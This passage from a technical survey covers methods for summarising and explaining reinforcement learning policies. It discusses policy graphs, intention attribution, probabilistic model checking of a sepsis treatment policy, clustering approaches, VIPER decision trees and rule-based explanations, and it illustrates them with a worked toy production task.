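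Domènech i Vila and colleagues tested two kinds of substitute for the original agent in 500 new episodes each. The greedy kind always takes the original's most frequent action in a state, and the stochastic kind takes each action as often as the original did. In two of the five layouts, the greedy substitutes consistently earned more reward than the originals. In another, the greedy substitutes failed, while the stochastic ones did almost as well as the originals. They recommend the stochastic version for explanations because it matches the original's behaviour more reliably. A greedy substitute can remove noise that the graph should explain along with the rest of the behaviour.

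The choice of features mattered most when the agents depended on each other. In a layout where neither agent could make soup alone, the substitutes needed the partner's position as a feature to get good results. In most of the other layouts, they could manage without features about the partner, though adding its position often helped.

They also calculated the probability of the original agents' recorded behaviour under each graph. This measure doesn't depend on reward, but it favours simple graphs. The smallest set of features gave the best scores because there were fewer states to predict. A graph with a single state would predict the next state with certainty but give no useful information about the agent's progress. The scores are therefore comparable only between graphs that describe states in the same way.

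### What a successful substitute leaves open

Two agents can earn the same reward in different ways. If a robot can reach its goal by two equally short routes, a substitute that always goes left earns as much as an original that always goes right. Comparing the agents' actions in the states that the original visits is more informative than comparing their rewards. Comparing where each agent goes when it acts alone matters too, because a small difference in actions can lead the substitute into states that the original never reaches, where the graph has no data.

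But a graph's predictions can be wrong even when a substitute that acts from it takes the same actions as the original agent. In the production task, a substitute that acts from the coarse chain takes the agent's action in all eight states, so it would pass any test of reward or behaviour. The chain still predicts the wrong number of actions from 0010, and it predicts runs that never happen.

A substitute uses only the actions on the graph's nodes. After each action, the real environment determines the next state and the substitute looks it up in the graph, so it never uses the arrows. To test the arrows, we have to run the chain by itself and compare its forecasts with what the agent does, as Topin and Veloso did in their n-step experiment.

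### Checking the exact chain

If the environment's transition function is available, there is no need to estimate the arrows from samples. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that combines reinforcement learning with Storm, a probabilistic model checker. A model checker takes a formal description of a system and a precisely stated property, and calculates whether the property holds or how probable it is.

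The tool builds the chain from the starting state. It gets the policy's action in that state, looks up every possible next state and its probability in the model of the environment, and adds them to the chain. It repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. The chain therefore contains only the states that the agent can reach under its policy. In the production task with ρ = 0.2, a search from 0000 finds four non-terminal states and never reaches a state with item 2.

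Users state properties in a formal language called probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). Two of its basic expressions are "eventually", written ◇, and "until", written U. For an agent that starts in 0000,

P₌?(◇ 0010) = 0.8

is the probability that it will at some point hold only item 3, and so have to remake item 4. The query

P₌?(¬0010 U end) = 0.2

gives the probability that it finishes without ever being in that state. A user can also ask whether a probability stays below a limit, for example whether the agent has to remake item 4 in at most half of its runs. Here the answer is no.

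These answers have no sampling error, which matters most for rare events. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 runs, someone who watches 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. A model checker calculates its probability directly from the exact chain. Because the chain has one node for every reachable state, it is more useful for answering specific questions than as a summary for a person to read. The tool ignores unreachable states but still can't handle very large state spaces.

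### A treatment policy for sepsis

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies the tool to an agent that chooses doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The environment is a benchmark with 717 states and 25 actions, derived from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The model of the environment has 112,821 transitions. Once the policy fixes the action in each state, 35,045 transitions remain, and all 717 states are still reachable.

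The probability of survival under the policy is 0.8751. Gross also had the model checker calculate the best and worst survival probabilities that any policy could achieve in this model. These were 0.8751 and 0.633, so the agent's policy is as good as possible by this measure. A chain for one policy couldn't show this, because it leaves out the actions the agent doesn't take. Other queries show that about 21.6% of patients survive without ever receiving either treatment, and that more than half receive the maximum dose of fluids at some point.

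Gross then combined the chain with explanations of single decisions. He removed each feature from the network's input in turn, rebuilt the chain and measured how much the probability of survival changed. Removing the dose of fluids over the previous four hours changed it far more than removing any other feature. He also ranked the features in each state by shuffling their values and checking how often the action changed. The previous dose ranked first in 93.4% of the states, and a patient passes through at least one such state with probability 1.

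Gross suggests that the agent may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. This hypothesis has the same limits as other claims based on feature attribution. In particular, the previous dose may be correlated with the patient's condition. But the high survival probability alone would have given no reason to look for this weakness. A later paper, also titled *COOL-MC* (2026), applies the same approach to policies for maintaining a network of bridges.

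### Exact answers about an estimated model

Gross contrasts the exact probabilities from model checking with earlier evaluations of sepsis policies, which had statistical error because they estimated a policy's value from patient records. But the transition probabilities in his model are also estimated from such records, and model checking can't remove the error in those estimates. A probability of 0.8751 is therefore exact for the benchmark but may be wrong for hospital patients.

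The records date from 2001 to 2012, and Gross warns that medical practice may have changed since. He also notes that grouping patients loses clinical detail. Each of the 716 clinical states is a cluster of similar conditions, so the model can have the same fault as the coarse chain. If two patients in a cluster have different prospects, the model gives both the same average, and the model checker cannot detect this. The benchmark's developers say nobody should use it to guide treatment.

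The tool also requires a policy without memory and a finite set of actions. A developer can include relevant parts of an agent's history in the state, but this adds states and transitions. Where no model of the environment exists, as with many robots and commercial systems, someone has to estimate one from data before model checking can begin. The guarantee then depends, as an Abstract Policy Graph does, on which states the data cover and whether states that share a description have the same future.

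## Can a policy graph say what the agent is trying to do?

A transition matrix shows what an agent will probably do and where that leads, but not what the agent is trying to achieve. Someone who sees the agent make item 4 in state 0010 may expect an explanation such as "it needs item 4 to make item 1." Researchers have tried to get such explanations from policy graphs, although the earliest policy graphs could explain only the next action.

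### Questions about the next action

*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a system that answers people's questions about a robot they work with. Hayes and Shah point out that even a co-worker who can read the robot's control code may learn little about its behaviour. The system works with controllers that use hand-written rules, tables of learned values or deep networks.

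A person first writes predicates, which are statements that are true or false in a given state, such as "I have the part". States in which the same predicates are true form one node of the graph. A node can therefore have several actions, each with its own probability, whereas Topin and Veloso's algorithm never puts states with different actions in the same node. *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* gives an example from the cooking game Overcooked-AI, in which the agent stands in front of the onions holding a dish. It moves right 80% of the time. Otherwise it tries to take an onion, which changes nothing because its hands are full.

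Hayes and Shah's system answers three types of question. In the production task, with one predicate for each item, they work like this:

| Question | Procedure | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| When do you make item 4? | Collect the states where the agent makes item 4 and find the shortest description that fits them and no others | When I don't have item 4 |
| Why didn't you make item 1? (in 0010) | Find the most similar states where the agent does make item 1 and list the predicates that differ | Because I don't have item 4 |
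| What will you do when you have item 3? | Collect the states with item 3 and describe where the agent takes each action | Make item 1 if I have item 4, otherwise make item 4 |

The second procedure is close to Elashkin and Grumberg's search for the nearest counterfactual state. None of the three procedures uses the graph's arrows, so the first answer is the same for 0000 and 0010, even though the agent does different things after each.

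Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, object that such answers cover only immediate results and ignore the agent's goals. They liken this to a cook explaining that they put a pot on the hob because the pot was full of water and the hob was free. A real cook would say they were making pasta. According to research by the psychologist Bertram Malle, which they cite, people explain about three in four intentional actions by giving reasons of this kind.

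### Desires and intentions as probabilities

To get closer to the cook's answer, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues add goals to the graph. The user proposes a "desire" d, which consists of a set of states S_d and an action a_d that fulfils the desire in those states. For a cleaning robot, the states could be those where the battery is low and the charger is near, and the action would be docking. The agent's "intention" in state s is the probability that it will fulfil the desire if it starts from there:

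I_d(s) = Σ P(p) × P(a_d | last state of p)

The sum runs over all paths p from s to a state in S_d that don't fulfil the desire on the way. P(p) is the product of the transition probabilities along p. Despite the psychological names, I_d(s) is the probability that a Markov chain starting at s reaches a state in S_d and the agent takes the right action there.

A graph with loops can have infinitely many paths, so the algorithm works backwards. It gives each state in S_d the probability that the agent takes a_d there. It then multiplies this amount by the probability of each transition into the state, adds the result to the state where the transition starts, and repeats from there. It stops following an amount once it falls below a small threshold, usually 0.0001. The algorithm also ignores transitions that fulfil the desire, because counting repeated fulfilments could push the total above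 1.

In the fine chain of the production task with ρ = 0.2, for example, the agent keeps item 4 one time in five when it makes item 3. If the desire is to make item 1 while holding items 3 and 4, the state "3 and 4" starts with an intention of 1. The agent reaches that state from "4 but not 3" either directly, with probability 0.2, or through "3 but not 4", with probability 0.8, so the intention in "4 but not 3" is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. The table also shows two other desires, making item 4 while holding only item 3 and making item 2 while holding items 3 and 4.

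| Abstract state | Make item 1 | Make item 4 while holding item 3 | Make item 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither 3 nor 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4 but not 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 but not 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### What, how and why

A user can ask what the agent intends to do in a state. The answer lists every desire whose intention is at least C, a commitment threshold the user sets between 0 and 1. With C = 0.5, the answer for state 0000 lists two desires, to make item 1 and to make item 4 while holding item 3.

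To answer how the agent will fulfil a desire, the algorithm repeatedly moves to the possible next state with the highest intention until it reaches S_d. The resulting plan is plausible but can depend on an unlikely transition, because the algorithm ignores how likely each next state is. A second algorithm therefore samples paths according to their probabilities. It counts a path as a success if it reaches S_d and as a failure if the intention drops below C.

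The answer to why the agent takes action a depends on how much the action is expected to raise the intention:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) I_d(s′) − I_d(s)

A positive result means the action furthers the desire. If the result isn't positive, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues treat the action as a possible gamble, like buying a lottery ticket. They then report how likely the intention is to stay the same or rise, and its average value if it does.

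In one example, an Overcooked agent is holding a dish next to a finished soup. It intends to serve soup, with a value of 0.82. Its plan is to pick up the soup, move right, move down and deliver it. The reason given for picking up the soup, a 0.99 probability of an expected increase of 0.01, is hard to interpret without the plan.

The formula is even less informative for a deterministic policy, because I_d(s) is already the average intention over the states that the agent's action leads to. The expected increase is therefore always zero unless the action itself fulfils the desire. In state 0010, the agent is certain to make item 1 both before and after it makes item 4, so the formula can't show that a4 helps. It also doesn't show that a1 would waste a step, since the agent would still be certain to finish afterwards.

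### How much behaviour do the desires explain?

Raising the threshold C makes attributed intentions more reliable but leaves more of the agent's behaviour unexplained. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure interpretability as the share of time the agent spends in states where its intention reaches C, and reliability as the average intention in those states, weighted by how often the agent visits them.

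In the production task with random starting states and ρ = 0.2, the agent has an intention of at least 0.5 to make item 4 while holding item 3 in 58% of its steps, and its average intention in those steps is 0.89. Raising the threshold C from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the share of steps to 27% and raises the average intention to 1.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on Overcooked-AI, using graphs built from 1,500 episodes per agent. They proposed three kinds of desire: to serve soup, to put an onion in an empty pot, and to add an onion to a pot that already has some. With C = 0.5, the results varied widely. In a kitchen where one agent has to pass ingredients and dishes to the other over a counter, the receiving agent had an intention 77% of the time, with a reliability of 91%. Its partner had none, because it could reach neither the pots nor the serving area. Explaining the partner's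 behaviour would require other desires, such as putting an onion on the counter. In a cramped kitchen with a single pot, the agents that specialised in serving had an intention only about 15% of the time and seemed idle for most of the remaining time.

The method also revealed a failure that was not apparent from the score. In one kitchen, an agent trained to work with an imitation of a human player never reached a state where it could fulfil any of the desires. The pair still scored about 102 points because the agent's partner did all the work.

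Plotting the intentions over time can show where the explanations fail. In one episode, the graph gave no intention for about 80 steps. Both pots contained finished soup, but the partner kept putting onions on the counter instead of the plate the agent needed. Later, the agent stood by the serving area holding soup and kept trying to pick up an onion. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned to keep the counter clear and had never seen an onion there while carrying soup.

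They also argue that desires help to judge whether the predicates are good. Suppose an agent is rewarded for going up at a green light and penalized for going up at a red one. It always goes up at green and left at yellow, and at red it chooses at random among the three directions other than up. A graph that merges yellow with green leaves less uncertainty about the next action than one that merges yellow with red, mainly because green is rare. But only the second graph keeps green separate, so only it can represent the rule for earning the reward.

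### Explaining how cars drive

*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 830 recorded drives from nuScenes, an autonomous driving dataset. Each drive lasts about 20 seconds, with two observations per second. Humans drove the cars, so the study shows how the method could explain an autonomous vehicle but doesn't explain one.

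Montese and colleagues described each state with eleven features, such as speed, position in the lane and whether a pedestrian or stop sign was ahead. They converted the measurements of speed, acceleration and steering into actions such as braking or turning left. They also wrote a list of safe desires, such as keeping to the lane or braking for a pedestrian, and a list of unsafe ones, such as ignoring a stop sign. A desire here can have several actions that fulfil it. With C = 0.5, they found:

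| Desire | Share of time with the intention | Probability of fulfilment |
|---|---|---|
| any desire | 75.7% | 92.0% |
| any safe desire | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
| let pedestrians cross at a crosswalk | 1.0% | 83.6% |
| ignore a stop sign | 3.2% | 90.2% |

Most of the explained behaviour behind the high overall figures is lane keeping. A car fulfils the lane-keeping desire if it is driving forward in its lane with no turn planned and then goes straight, accelerates or brakes. This covers almost anything a driver would do on an open road, so attributing the intention to the car explains little.

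The figure for stop signs is also less alarming because it can include cars that stop in time. A car fulfils the desire to ignore a stop sign if it takes any action other than braking or stopping while it is moving near the sign, so a driver who waits half a second before braking counts as having ignored it.

Some findings were about the data. The graph for night drives never showed an intention to approach or ignore a stop sign. Montese and colleagues suggest that there may have been no stop signs on those drives, the labels may be wrong, or the car's vision system may have failed. In another drive, the intention to change lanes appeared later than the manoeuvre, and they traced the delay to a lane divider missing from the dataset's map.

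In the same drive, another car cut in without signalling and the driver braked. When Montese and colleagues queried the graph for the reason, the best answer was that braking had a 0.2 probability of raising the intention to change lanes to the left by 0.008. The obvious reason was to avoid a collision, but the list of desires didn't include avoiding collisions.

### When a likely outcome isn't a goal

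The braking example shows how much the explanations depend on who proposes the desires. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues chose to have a person propose them because goals inferred from statistics alone could reflect spurious correlations, and users would still have to work out why the agent might want those goals. If a desire is missing, the graph may show no intention or give the wrong reason. A long period without an intention can alert the user to the missing desire, but a plausible wrong reason may not.

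A side effect can also have a high intention probability. In the production task, the agent has an intention of 0.8 in state 0001 to make item 4 while holding item 3. But it needs a second item 4 only because making item 3 usually uses up the first, and it would finish sooner if the first one survived. The explanation for why it takes a3 also mistakes this side effect for a goal. Of the three desires in the table, only this one can become more probable after a3, so the method suggests that the agent makes item 3 in order to make another item 4. The problem can't be detected from this desire's figures of 58% and 89%, which are not far from those of the best Overcooked agent.

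Changing the environment is one way to tell a goal from a side effect. If the rules are changed so that item 4 always survives, an agent starting from 0000 never makes a second item 4, but it still makes item 1. The original graph can't predict this because it contains only transitions that occurred under the old rules. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for questions about why an agent did not take another action. If the agent rarely or never took that action in a state, the graph contains little or no evidence about what would have happened. They think a full answer would require a causal model.

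An agent can fulfil a desire by accident. As a baseline, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues built graphs for an agent that chose its actions at random. Its reliability was high in the few states where it was likely to choose a fulfilling action by chance, but in the kitchen with a single pot it spent less than 0.1% of its time in those states. A user who looked only at reliability could wrongly conclude that this agent had a purpose.

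Conversely, an agent with a low intention may still have a goal, because I_d(s) depends on the environment and other agents as well as on the policy. The Overcooked agent that was waiting for a plate could have been trying to serve soup the whole time, but its partner made success unlikely.

### Attribution as a prediction

The graph is built only from observations, so it contains no information about the computation behind the agent's actions. If two agents always behave alike, they get the same graph and the same intentions, even if one plans ahead and the other looks up each action in a table. The word "intention" can suggest a plan inside the agent that the method cannot detect.

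Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, accept that some agents may have no explicit intentions and that attributing intentions to them may not be strictly correct. They argue that the attribution should be judged by whether it is useful, reliable and easy to understand, because people constantly explain behaviour this way. Their method replaces an impression based on a few observations with a testable probability.

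This is a good defence of I_d(s) as a forecast. A supervisor who wants to know whether a robot will dock before its battery runs out doesn't need to know whether it plans to. But the reliability figures above don't test the forecast independently, because they average intentions calculated from the graph itself. If the graph merges states with different futures, those intentions can be wrong.

In the coarse chain of the production task, for example, the intention to make item 3 is 0.5 from "no item 4", although the true probability is 1 from 0000 and 0 from 0010. To find such errors, someone would have to run the agent again and count how often it fulfils the desire from each starting state.

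## How else can a whole policy be summarised?

A policy graph can't show differences between states in the same group. Topin and Veloso group states by action and value, but researchers have also grouped them by the activity inside the agent's network and by the features the agent uses. Others summarise a policy without a graph, using a set of rules or a few recorded moments.

### Clusters inside the network

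In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) studied deep Q-networks, which estimate the Q-value of every action from the screen of an Atari game. For 120,000 game states, they recorded the activations of the network's last hidden layer, which are the 512 numbers this layer produces just before the network calculates the Q-values. They treated two states as similar if their activations were similar.

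To build a graph, they compressed the activations to two coordinates with t-SNE, a technique that keeps similar points close together, and added the estimated value as a third. They then divided the states into 15 to 25 clusters with an algorithm that also uses the states just before and after each one, so consecutive states tend to fall into the same cluster. An arrow from one cluster to another represents everything the agent does between entering the first and entering the second, which can take many steps. A reader can follow a long game on such a graph, but not the individual actions.

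In Breakout, three clusters contain the states in which the agent digs a tunnel through the left side of the wall. The agent stays in these clusters until it finishes the tunnel, then moves to clusters in which it tries to keep the ball above the bricks. These transitions are better evidence of a strategy than a saliency map that marks the tunnel, because they record what the agent did. They don't show whether the agent would dig elsewhere if someone moved the bricks. In Pacman, the clusters show that the agent collects the four bonus bricks in a regular order, starting at the bottom left.

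States that look alike can produce different activations. A fault in the Breakout emulator sometimes lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel, and the states where this happens form their own cluster, with values as high as those for a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues take this as a sign that the network represents the game's dynamics as well as its pixels.

But activations also reflect differences that never affect the agent's behaviour. For example, action a2 in the production task has a Q-value of −4 in state 0011, where it would use up both ingredients, and −1 in state 0111, where the agent already has item 2. A network that estimates both values correctly must have different activations in the two states, although the agent takes a1 in both. A clustering algorithm might therefore put the two states in different clusters.

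Topin and Veloso object that a human operator has to form the groups and work out what their states have in common. Zahavy and colleagues' clustering algorithm forms the groups automatically, but someone still has to look at the states in each one to interpret it. The graph also leaves out any transition with a probability below 0.1, which makes it easier to read but could hide a failure that happens on one visit in twenty to a cluster.

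Clusters also may not meet the lumpability condition, as Zahavy and colleagues acknowledge. In their example, an agent walks through a maze to a ball and back, partly over the same squares. Clusters based on position alone mix the outward and return trips, just as the coarse chain of the production task mixes states with and without item 3. The clusters separated when the researchers gave the return trip its own coordinates.

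### Groups with descriptions in words

In *CAPS*, McCalmone, Le and colleagues (2022) tried to make policy graphs readable for people who know nothing about reinforcement learning. Their method uses fewer than 500 recorded time steps and works with both deterministic and stochastic policies. It treats two states as similar if their features, the agent's actions and the estimated values are all similar.

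The clustering algorithm, CLTree, scatters artificial points evenly among the recorded ones and trains a decision tree to tell the two apart. The tree separates out the regions where recorded points are dense, and each region becomes a group. Users can merge groups by cutting the tree closer to its root, or split them by cutting it further down.

To recommend a height, the program minimises the sum of three terms:

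ζ(C) + H(C) + α|C|

C is the set of groups at that height. H(C) is the average entropy of the actions within each group, which is zero if every group has only one action. |C| is the number of groups, and α sets how strongly the formula penalises a large graph. ζ(C) is the average squared difference between each group's mean value and the value that the graph predicts from the next groups. As published, the prediction is

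γ Σ P(c, c′) V(c′)

where V(c′) is the mean value of group c′. This formula leaves out the reward for the step itself, which matters in the production task because nearly every step costs 1.

| Chain | Groups | H(C) | ζ(C) as published | ζ(C) with the reward added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coarse | 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| fine | 4 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The published formula ranks the coarse chain above the fine one even without a penalty for size, although only the fine chain is exact. Adding the reward to the formula puts the fine chain first as long as α is below 0.33. Both chains have the right action for every state, so this kind of test can detect bad groups that a comparison of actions would miss.

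Once the groups are final, the program describes them using statements that the user has written, such as "the car is moving left slowly". Hayes and Shah's system uses a statement only if it is true of every state in a group. McCalmon and colleagues found that this rule often left groups without a description, so their program includes any statement that is true of enough of the group's states. A label can therefore be false for a minority of the states in its group. The program uses "or" to join statements that cannot both be true, such as "moving left" and "moving right". The statements don't influence the clustering, so a badly chosen one makes a label less useful but doesn't change the arrows.

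The program also marks the 10% of groups it rates as most critical. For a stochastic policy, these are the groups in which the choice of action is most certain. Certainty is an imperfect sign of importance, though, because an agent can also consistently choose the same action when the choice doesn't affect the outcome.

In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The graph shows that the agent varies its actions at the bottom until the car is high on the left slope, a state the program marks as critical. The agent then usually stops accelerating and lets the car's momentum carry it up the other side.

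McCalmone and colleagues compared graphs by their fidelity, the share of about 2,000 of the agent's actions that matched the action on the graph. Their graphs matched the agent about as often as, or more often than, those of Topin and Veloso and of Zahavy and colleagues, except in a grid world, where Topin and Veloso's matched it more often. Fidelity doesn't test whether a graph's arrows are correct. They also tested the graphs with users.

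A graph of the agent's own behaviour can't show what would happen if it acted differently. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023), in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, extended CAPS by changing the agent's action in critical states. They also added to each node the time the agent needs to reach the goal and the probability that it fails. In state 0011 of the production task, for example, the agent needs one action to finish, but five if it is made to take a2 first. Readers can use this comparison to answer "why not a2?", but only for states and actions that someone has tried.

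### Groups that share the same important features

Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023), in *ASAP*, criticise CAPS for clustering states by value. If two groups have similar descriptions and differ mainly in value, a user without an intuitive sense of state values will struggle to see why they are separate. Bekkemoen and Langseth also argue that grouping states by action and then using the groups to explain the actions is circular. Their method groups states only by which features matter to the policy.

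The method gives each state s an attention map g, with a number between 0 and 1 for every feature. It then makes a masked state:

ŝ = g ⊙ s + (1 − g) ⊙ s_baseline

A feature with an attention of 1 keeps its value, and one with an attention of 0 takes its value from a baseline state. Bekkemoen and Langseth use the start state as the baseline rather than zeros, which could produce an impossible state, such as a person with a height of 0 metres.

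Two neural networks learn the groups and the maps together. Training minimises how much masking changes the policy's action probabilities, keeps the maps sparse, and pushes each state towards a single group. The policy therefore needs roughly the same features for all the states in a group.

We can work out by hand what an ideal version would do in the production task. Take 0000 as the baseline and find the fewest features that preserve each action:

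| States | Action | Features the mask must keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0000, 0010, 0100, 0110 | a4 | none |
| 0001, 0101 | a3 | item 4 |
| 0011, 0111 | a1 | items 3 and 4 |

These are the groups of the coarse chain. The mask has to preserve only the current action, so it can't separate 0000 from 0010, which differ in what the agent does after a4.

The maps also depend on the baseline. In the first row, no feature seems to matter, although the agent takes a4 because it lacks item 4. The baseline state also lacks item 4, so masking that feature changes nothing. If the baseline is 0011 instead, the groups stay the same, but the map for a4 marks item 4, the map for a3 marks item 3, and the map for a1 marks nothing.

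For Mountain Car, Bekkemoen and Langseth describe two groups in which the agent accelerates left. Only the car's velocity matters in the first group, and it matters less in the second. Their graph shows what information the agent uses, while the CAPS graph for the same task shows where the car is and what the agent does there.

Attention alone doesn't determine the action. Suppose a driving agent looks only at the traffic light, stops at red and goes at green. Both situations could have the same attention map and end up in one group. Bekkemoen and Langseth report that with enough groups, each is often related to one action, so separating the actions may require a larger graph. The method also requires a policy whose gradients are available and states with a few features that people can understand.

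### Changing the agent to suit the graph

These methods all leave the agent's training unchanged. *ATA* (2025), short for "Abstract-Train-Abstract", instead trains the agent on abstract states to make its policy easier to summarise. A second round of clustering merges these states, grouping only those that have the same action. The approach is based on the observation that graphs with larger clusters tend to have higher fidelity.

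The reported fidelity is up to 26.63% higher than the best earlier method's, and the agents still earn competitive rewards. In a user study, people also predicted the agents' actions more accurately. But this approach can't explain an agent already trained another way. It produces a new agent, and the developers have to decide whether that agent is good enough to use.

A single action in each cluster isn't enough to make the arrows reliable, as the coarse chain shows.

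| Method | When two states are similar | Question the grouping favours |
|---|---|---|
| Topin and Veloso | Same action, similar value | What will the agent do over the next few steps? |
| Zahavy and colleagues | Similar activations | Which situations does the network represent differently? |
| McCalmone and colleagues | Similar features, actions and values | What is the situation, and what does the agent do in it? |
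| Bekkemoen and Langseth | Same features matter to the action | What information does the agent use, and when? |
| *ATA* | Same action, after training on abstract states | Which action will the agent take here? |

### Turning a network into a decision tree

Rules are a more common substitute for a policy than graphs. Saulières counts 17 works that imitate a trained agent with a decision tree and nine that use a graph. The best-known method for making such trees is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) developed in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* to prove that a policy is safe.

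The obvious way to fit a tree is to record the network playing and train the tree to predict its actions. The trouble is that the tree, like a substitute agent that acts from a policy graph, can stray into states that the network never visits. An earlier algorithm, DAGGER, solves this by letting the student play and asking the teacher what it would have done. VIPER follows the same procedure but gives more weight to states where a mistake could be costly:

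1. Run the network and record each state with the network's action.
2. Draw a training set from these records, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. Train a decision tree on this set with CART, a standard algorithm.
4. Run the tree, label every state it reaches with the action that the network would take, and add these to the records.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and keep the tree that performs best.

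The weight of a state is

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where the minimum is over all actions and both functions are the network's. It measures how much return the tree could lose by taking the worst action in that state.

In the production task, the weight is 4 in state 0011 and 1 in each of the other seven states. A tree with two questions can reproduce the policy exactly, so the weights make no difference to it. They do matter for a tree with only one question, whether the agent holds item 4. If it doesn't, the tree chooses a4. If it does, the tree has to choose a3 or a1, each of which is wrong in two states. The states where a3 is wrong have a total weight of 5, compared with 2 for a1, so the algorithm chooses a1. That tree finishes the task from four of the eight starting states. The tree with a3 never finishes, because it never makes item 1.

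But the weight can overstate the danger. It is 4 in state 0011 only because of action a2, which neither tree would take. The second tree's mistake there is to take a3, which wastes one step each time.

Bastani and colleagues justify the weights with a theorem about the actual loss, V(s) − Q(s, π(s)), where π is the tree's policy. The expected total of this loss over a run of the tree equals the network's expected return minus the tree's. They also show that the number of matching actions can be a poor guide to how well an imitation performs. In a task they construct, one policy disagrees with the teacher on a tiny share of its steps and earns nothing, while another disagrees on a large share and earns almost the maximum.

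VIPER produced trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes that achieved perfect scores in cart-pole, a simplified Pong and Atari Pong. For Atari Pong, the trees used the positions and speeds of objects instead of the screen. They were about a tenth the size of DAGGER's trees. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible balance between size and performance.

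A tree with hundreds of nodes can be hard to understand even though it has a rule for every state. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls VIPER's deep trees explainable but not interpretable, because people can't carry out the calculation themselves.

### What the rules leave out

A decision tree gives an action for every possible state, including states that don't appear in any recording. It remains correct if the environment changes but the policy doesn't.

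For the same reason, the tree can't show which states the agent will reach. The rule "if item 4 is missing, make it" doesn't indicate how often item 4 will be missing. To find out, someone has to combine the rules with the transition function.

Bastani and colleagues had to do this to prove that their tree never loses the simplified Pong, in which a paddle keeps a ball from falling off the bottom of the screen. They described both the tree and the ball's motion with linear equations and inequalities. A solver then checked whether the ball always comes back up within a fixed number of steps, wherever it starts in the upper half of the screen. It found a starting position from which the tree loses, which they could correct by making the paddle slightly longer.

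They had no equations for Atari Pong, so they couldn't prove that the tree never loses. They checked only its robustness, meaning whether small changes to the state can change the action. For cart-pole, they used an approximation of the physics to calculate a region from which the pole returns to balance. A tree makes such checks easier, because a large network combined with the same equations usually takes far too long to verify.

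### Rules in logic

A decision tree tests one feature at a time, so it has to repeat a general principle for every object to which it applies. Inductive logic programming, a technique that learns logical rules from examples and background knowledge, can use variables instead. For the production task, suppose the background knowledge includes which items are ingredients of which others, and which are needed for the goal. A single rule then covers all eight states:

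The agent makes item X if X is needed, the agent doesn't have X, and the agent has all the ingredients of X.

This rule replaces the three branches of the tree and mentions no particular item, so someone could test it on a task with different items. It is simple because someone supplied the relations "needed" and "ingredient of". If the learner has only statements about individual items, it can't find this rule.

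Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, learn rules of this type from samples of an agent's behaviour. As in Hayes and Shah's system, the user defines the statements. Veronese and colleagues focus on how to measure the rules without relying on users' opinions, and propose four measures:

- The activation rate is how well the rules for an action match when the agent takes it.
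- Feature coverage is how much each feature contributes to the rules.
- Syntactic distance is how much two sets of rules differ in their form.
- Semantic distance is how much they differ in their meaning.

The activation rate is calculated separately for each action, so it can show that rules describe one part of a policy well and another badly. An overall fidelity score could hide this. In the production task, for example, a1 makes up 40% of the agent's steps, so rules that were right about every a1 and wrong about half of the other actions would still match 70% of the steps.

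Researchers can use the two distances to compare an agent at different stages of training, or to compare several agents. Veronese and colleagues point out that a policy can change while its return stays the same, if the agent switches to an equally good strategy. They tested the measures on an agent at a road intersection, on cooperating agents in a warehouse and on competing agents. They report signs of specialisation and coordination that were not visible in the agents' returns alone.

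### Testing an explanation by running it

Written explanations are easy to read, but it can be hard to tell whether they are true of the agent. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) address this in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* by turning each explanation back into rules that a computer can run.

A user asks a question such as "When will you brake?", and a language model translates it into a database query that collects the recorded states where the agent took that action. The program converts each feature into a category such as low or high, groups the states with k-means, and keeps the most frequent combinations of categories in each group until they cover a set share of it. The explanation includes a feature only if it has the same category in all the combinations kept. A fixed template then turns these features and their categories into a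 sentence. Terra and colleagues also tried three language models for this last step, but the models left out information and made mistakes.

To test the explanation, the program makes a rule from each condition. If the same condition occurs with several actions, the rules choose the action with the highest weight, which depends on how often the condition and the action occur together. If no condition fits a state, the program uses the nearest one. It then measures three things:

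- coverage, based on the share of recorded states that fit no condition
- fidelity, the share of recorded actions that the rules reproduce
- the reward the rules earn when they control the agent

The production task shows why the last test is necessary. Suppose the records come from many complete runs with random starting states, all the a4 states are in one group, and the program keeps combinations until they cover 70% of that group. States 0010 and 0110 account for 75% of the a4 steps, so the program drops 0000 and 0100, and the explanation becomes "the agent makes item 4 when it has item 3 but not item 4".

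The two dropped states make up 10% of all steps, and no rule covers them. State 0000 is one item away from the condition for a4 and one item away from the condition for a3, which is to have item 4 but not item 3. If the tie goes to a3, the attempt fails and the agent repeats it forever. The rules still reproduce 90% of the recorded actions, but the quarter of runs that start in 0000 or 0100 all get stuck.

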